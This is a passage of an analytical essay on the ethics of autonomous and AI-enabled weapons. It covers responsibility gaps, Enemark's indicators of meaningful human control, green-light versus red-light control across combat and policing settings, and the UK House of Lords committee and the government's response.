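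Miller adds that institutions can close gaps by redesigning people's jobs. In the invented example, the army could have made one officer answerable for testing the software in farmland before anyone used it there. If that officer had skipped the test, they would be to blame, whereas no one was under the old arrangement. Miller would also consider making a whole unit criminally liable, with heavier punishment for commanders than for their subordinates.

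Miller discusses a weapon similar to the drone in the example. In his case, a single attacker approaches, and a human could physically stop the weapon from firing but has no time to make a reliable judgement. Miller thinks using it might be justified if the attacker would otherwise cause massive loss of civilian life, and he holds the commanders who decided to use it jointly responsible for the outcome, good or bad. There was no such danger on the farm, so he would probably put most of the blame on the commander and little on the operator.

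Miller's idea of joint responsibility is more useful than searching for a single culprit, but it works less well for mistakes. It begins with people who share an aim, and the drone crew in his example want to kill the man only if he is planting a bomb. Nobody in the invented example wanted to kill farm workers. Their responsibility has to come from what each of them knew or should have known, which is enough to blame a commander who ignored a warning. If nobody could have foreseen the fault, punishing the unit would look like the scapegoating Enemark describes, with more people involved. Miller can say that the leaders still knew the weapon was unpredictable, but every weapon is unpredictable to some extent, so he needs to say how much unpredictability is too much.

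*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. Enemark could accept most of this, since his conditions are meant to guide those choices.

Champagne and Tonkens offer a simpler solution in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This is a hard case for Enemark. A general who accepts seems to fit his description of a scapegoat, having been designated beforehand and perhaps not understanding the software. But the general also agreed to the role and could have refused to let the weapon be used. Someone who expects to go to prison for a drone's mistakes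 has a strong reason to ask about problems like the irrigation pipes before allowing its use. Still, consent does not make the general the cause of a fault that nobody could have found, and punishing the general would not repair it.

### Limits before launch and human error

Nathan Wood argued in 2025 that when users set limits on a weapon before launch, they extend their own will through it. On this view, it matters less whether anyone can intervene later, because a human has already made the important decision. This fits Sparrow's later remark about weapons that transmit a commander's intentions. Wood's argument is convincing when the limits leave little room for error, as when a weapon clears mines in an area of open sea with no civilian ships. On the farm, the drone stayed inside its assigned area and attacked what its software identified as the right kind of object, but the strike was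 contrary to what the commander wanted. The limits show who took the risk, but whether the risk was reasonable depends on what that person knew about the farms.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller questions whether machines create a special problem. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an accident involving AI may leave nobody guilty of one. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, explains his answer that the same is true when a soldier kills civilians by mistake. The law does not treat every such death as a crime, and few people conclude that armies must stop using soldiers. The reply rejects framing the issue as humans versus machines, and the accountability gaps for targeting mistakes are described as "inevitable" in its title.

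Heller's comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks every wrongful death in war must end in a conviction. It does not address Sparrow's original case, in which the attack on the surrendering soldiers was no mistake. Nor does it show that a machine's mistakes are as easy to deal with as a soldier's. After a soldier's error, investigators can ask what he saw and why he fired, and the army can retrain or discipline him even if he committed no crime. They can question the drone's operator too, but she did not choose the truck as the target. The same software may be running on hundreds of other drones, and until someone finds the fault, each may mistake pipes for a rocket launcher.

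## How much human control does Enemark require, and when?

Enemark does not ask for a ban on AI in weapons. He wants every weapon system to be under meaningful human control, and he sets a stricter standard where more people could be hurt. Enemark credits Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with bringing the phrase into the debate in 2014. He likes the word "meaningful" because a human can take part in an attack without controlling it. To give the phrase more content, he proposes six indicators. Human control is meaningful, he thinks, if it:

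1. covers the weapon's critical functions;
2. leaves people time to use it;
3. does not rest on too much trust in AI;
4. avoids treating AI as a person;
5. allows fair blame for any wrongdoing;
6. is part of the weapon's design.

### What the indicators involve

Enemark treats selecting and engaging targets as clearly critical functions, but he is less sure about analysing intelligence, and he reports two views without choosing between them. On one view, software that sifts drone footage only helps humans make better decisions. On the other, picking out a possible target is already a step towards violence, so a drone should not carry an AI "analyst" that identifies targets from the drone's sensors.

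Timely control means a person can understand what the AI is doing and override it before it does harm. This may include time to check both the software's choice of target and its estimate of the damage. Enemark doesn't say how long this should take. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, who found that some writers ask only for "sufficient time" while others insist that a human must be able to intervene at any moment.

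Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Enemark thinks it probably explains some friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air defence system, whose operators failed to override it when it wrongly identified a target as an enemy. He also describes operators who doubt the machine but are too overloaded to do anything except follow it. Training won't give these operators more time, though it might make complacent ones more careful.

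The warning against treating AI as a person concerns machines with human voices or faces, which people may trust, protect or even blame as they would a colleague. Enemark's evidence to the House of Lords lists the other five indicators but leaves this one out. The omission matters little for most drones, although he sees a slight tendency to treat them as people when prototypes are called "loyal wingmen". It would matter more for the humanlike military robots he is now writing about.

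Enemark sees design as a way to make the other safeguards last. Engineers can make the software easier to understand, or slow it down so that people can keep up. He also wants them to build in some functions that only a human can perform. If operators could give AI control over firing by flicking a switch, some would probably do so under pressure. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) extends this concern about human control to a system's whole life, from before its development to the review after its use.

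### The Harpy and the limits of limits

One way to restrain a weapon is to limit where it can go and for how long. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that crashes into enemy radars, has both limits, but Enemark still thinks humans lack meaningful control of it. If people come close to the radar after launch, the Harpy will not abort the attack, and its users cannot always abort it either.

Enemark draws on work on human control by the jurist Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini. They add that a newer version can search for up to nine hours. In that time an enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school.

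Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over Project Maven, appeared with Enemark before the Lords committee in June 2023. She said at the hearing that the Harpy isn't really using AI, according to the transcript, UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Her remark doesn't damage Enemark's argument, because a simple machine that nobody can stop is as much out of control as a sophisticated one, but it does suggest that his standard is about automation in general.

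The example is less convincing if the weapon's search is tightly limited in time and area. If it searches an empty patch of desert for thirty seconds, hardly anything can change while it is in the air. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make an exception when these limits are so narrow that the human has in effect chosen the target. Enemark makes no such exception, because even the least strict arrangement he accepts requires someone who can stop the attack. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects to versions of human control that would never let a weapon operate fully autonomously, and Enemark's appears to be one of them.

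### Green lights and red lights

Enemark describes two ways for AI and a human to share control of an attack. Under green-light control, AI may select or recommend a target, but the weapon attacks only if a human decides to go ahead. Under red-light control, the weapon attacks within a set time unless a human stops it.

Red-light control works only with a working communications link, so Enemark wants designers to ensure that an attack cannot continue if the link breaks. Armed forces would then have to give up one of the advantages they want from AI, which is that a drone can carry on after losing contact. Some may be unwilling to do so. Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of an attack.

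The choice between the two arrangements depends on the target, the purpose and the surroundings. Attacking an object is less serious than attacking a person, and a missile on a steady course is also easier for software to recognise. Defending people in immediate danger is a better reason for haste than launching an attack or saving a drone with no one aboard. A cluttered environment, where civilians or friendly forces could be harmed, calls for more care than open sky or sea. Policing calls for still more care because there is a strong presumption against killing anyone in peacetime.

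Enemark leaves out police violence against objects, so there are fifteen possible combinations:

| Setting and target | To attack | To defend the drone | To defend people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-clutter war, objects | Red | Red | Red |
| Low-clutter war, people | Green | Green | Red, with extra time |
| Cluttered war, objects | Green | Red, with extra time | Red |
| Cluttered war, people | Never | Green | Green |
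| Policing, people | Never | Never | Green |

Enemark means different things by "never" in different settings. In policing, he objects to the violence itself, with or without AI. A police attack on someone who threatens nobody would resemble an execution, and saving a drone could not justify the risk to people nearby. In a cluttered war zone, he rules out only the use of AI for critical functions, so humans might still carry out the strike.

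Enemark partly justifies that rule by pointing out that satellite images reach a distant operator several seconds late. But they arrive just as late when no AI is involved, so the delay is a reason to be wary of all remote strikes in crowded places. He needs his other reason, the danger of trusting AI too much, to explain why AI makes such strikes worse.

The two entries for defending people against human attackers in war show how the scheme works. If an enemy pilot attacks a friendly aircraft that a drone is escorting, Enemark accepts red-light control because the need is urgent and few other people are in the sky, though he requires a little more time to intervene than he would against a missile. If the drone is protecting soldiers from gunmen in a city street, the need is just as urgent, but he requires a green light because an operator who is slow to stop the weapon could let it kill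 bystanders. He therefore accepts that some soldiers may die while the operator decides.

The purpose of an attack can be harder to establish than the table suggests. In the invented case of the farm workers, the drone's software misidentified a truck as a rocket launcher, and the drone fired because nobody stopped it within six seconds. Farmland with people working on it is cluttered, so if this was only an attack on an object, Enemark would have required a green light and the army should not have relied on a countdown. But if the army believed the launcher was about to fire on its troops, the drone was defending people and a red light could be enough. The software's mistake would then have created the emergency that justified weaker control. To prevent this, a human would have to confirm the threat before a red light was allowed, and Enemark doesn't include that step.

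### A comparison with Amoroso and Tamburrini

Amoroso and Tamburrini divide control into five levels. A human may choose the target alone, choose from a program's suggestions, approve a target that the program has selected, or supervise a program that attacks unless someone stops it. At the lowest level, no human is involved after launch. By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini require a human to choose the target, with or without suggestions, and would let states relax this requirement only by international agreement.

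They would allow the equivalent of a red light only for defence against objects. Enemark also allows it for attacking objects in low-clutter places and for defending people there against human attackers. He is apparently stricter than they are about cities, because their default would let a program suggest human targets for an attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme has two advantages over Enemark's. It distinguishes choosing between several targets from approving a single one, while Enemark counts both as green-light control. Someone who has to choose will probably think harder than someone who only has to agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini also call for more human control if a weapon learns, loiters or operates in a swarm, because these features make it less predictable. Under Enemark's table, a simple missile tracker and a system that has learned its own tactics need the same level of control.

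### Does doing nothing count as control?

The red light for attacking people is the hardest entry to reconcile with the rest of Enemark's work. He told the Lords committee that "only humans can do discrimination", yet here AI picks out a person and begins the attack. Enemark calls this joint control because a human can halt the attack, but if the human does nothing, the AI's choice of target stands.

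Enemark could say that the operator judged the situation and decided not to intervene. That is believable if she watched the enemy pilot open fire, but not if she was looking at another screen. Or he could say that a human made the judgement earlier, when sending the drone to protect the aircraft from anyone who attacked it. This is reasonable in an empty sky, but it comes close to Wood's view and would also help to excuse the use of the Harpy.

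Enemark's reasons for allowing red lights are mostly about results. When the target is an object in a low-clutter area, he accepts an operator who trusts the AI too much and has little time, because hardly anyone is likely to be hurt. A weapon can therefore do badly on two of his indicators and still count as under meaningful control. It would be clearer to say that weak control is acceptable when little is at stake.

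Surroundings can also change during a mission. Enemark notes that Iron Dome and Phalanx usually stay in one place, whereas a drone can fly from open sea to a town. In his Lords evidence, he says a weapon should stay in a low-clutter environment or its users should be able to remove it quickly. Nolan gave another reason not to generalise from missile defences. Their operators are on the spot and can look out of the window. A drone could switch to green-light control when civilians appear, but a person or system would have to detect them first.

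### When approval becomes routine

Green-light control avoids the problem of silence, but an operator may approve whatever the machine recommends. Enemark recognises the danger of a "rubber stamp" and claims only that a green light may reduce it. That claim seems right. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that automation bias is worse when a person's only job is to override decisions a machine has already made. Nolan told the committee that people are very poor at supervising machines that are usually correct, and that it is better to keep people actively involved.

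She doubted that anyone could eliminate automation bias. The week before the hearing, she had put a bug into her own code by accepting bad advice from ChatGPT, even though she knew about the bias.

A careful operator can also approve one action and have the machine carry out a different one. Nolan retold a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, about a navy pilot who meant to fire a dummy missile during an exercise. The aircraft's automatic system detected that something was blocking the firing tube and switched to another tube, so the pilot fired a live missile.

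These problems matter most for targeting aids, which analyse data and suggest whom or what to attack but leave the firing to people. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe AI as already embedded in intelligence, targeting and decision support in armed forces around the world. A targeting aid may meet a simple requirement for a human decision but leave the operator little to decide. How much she decides depends on factors missing from Enemark's table, such as how many recommendations she receives in an hour, whether she can see the evidence behind them and how often she rejects one.

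It is also unclear whether Enemark's strictest rule applies to software that recommends targets. Software that recommends people for air strikes in a city seems to fall under "never", since he counts AI recommendations as part of green-light control. But if analysing intelligence is not a critical function, the same software might be acceptable as a source of information. Enemark says that recommending a human target is "certainly critical" in policing, but he is less definite about war, where the question has more practical importance. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that policies on military AI need a careful classification of the ways humans can exercise control. Enemark's two lights are a start on such a classification, but they describe only the final decision.

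### What the Lords and the government did

Enemark asked the British government to write a specific concept of meaningful human control into its defence AI policy, and to consider what human control each kind of weapon needed. At the hearing, he said that the discussion should cover policing as well as war.

Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, was impatient with what he called "academic stasis". He proposed proceeding cautiously and letting machines take over judgements of discrimination and proportionality only once somebody had proved they could make them. Enemark answered that nobody could prove this because it was impossible. Houghton replied that the problem would then never arise, and Britain could still proceed cautiously. His reply works only if both men mean the same thing by proof. A general might accept excellent test results as proof, but for Enemark they would not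 show that the machine had made a moral judgement.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. UK Parliament's summary of the report, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), calls for human control at every stage from design to deployment and for an international agreement centred on human moral agency. This is close to what Enemark wanted, although other witnesses had also pressed for meaningful human control. The committee also recommended definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, although Enemark's book objects to terms like "partially autonomous".

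In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence refused to adopt any definition of autonomous weapons because campaigners might use it as the starting point for a ban. It did commit to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". It said a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. Enemark's table follows the same principle that the appropriate level of human control depends on context.

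But the ministry counts human involvement across a weapon's whole life, including testing, training and investigations afterwards, and sets no minimum for the moment of attack, so a weapon that nobody could stop after launch might still qualify. Taniel Yusef of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had warned the committee about this wording, asking who would decide what was appropriate and how anyone would check. Enemark was more welcoming and thought the phrase might be useful once its meaning was clarified. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British military policy since November 2024 has used the phrase "appropriate human oversight", which is no more precise.

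### The drone code

Enemark's *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics* (2023) offers eight voluntary principles for armed forces and police. One requires meaningful human control of critical functions and sets out the same five indicators as his evidence to the House of Lords. Another lets operators refuse to fire at an authorised target if they reasonably believe that the killing would be wrong. This right to refuse supports green-light control, because requiring an operator's approval means little if the operator cannot withhold it.

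In other respects, the code and the table differ. The code permits armed drones only to protect people who face an immediate threat of death or serious injury, which rules out every entry in the table for attacks or for defending a drone. Enemark can explain this difference because the table deals only with human control, while the code also addresses other worries about drones, such as how easily states resort to force. The code does not cover munitions that crash into their targets, such as the Harpy.

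A conflict over control itself is harder to explain. The code requires a human to be "indispensable" to the operation of critical functions. Enemark repeats this in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* (2023), while also asking for a "context-appropriate degree of control". Under a red light, the weapon needs a working link to a human, but that person does not have to do anything. Enemark may not have meant to rule out red lights, since he says in *A Code of Ethics for Drone Users* that a code should be short and memorable rather than detailed. Taken literally, though, the code would require a drone to wait for a human's approval before shooting down a missile about to hit a friendly aircraft.
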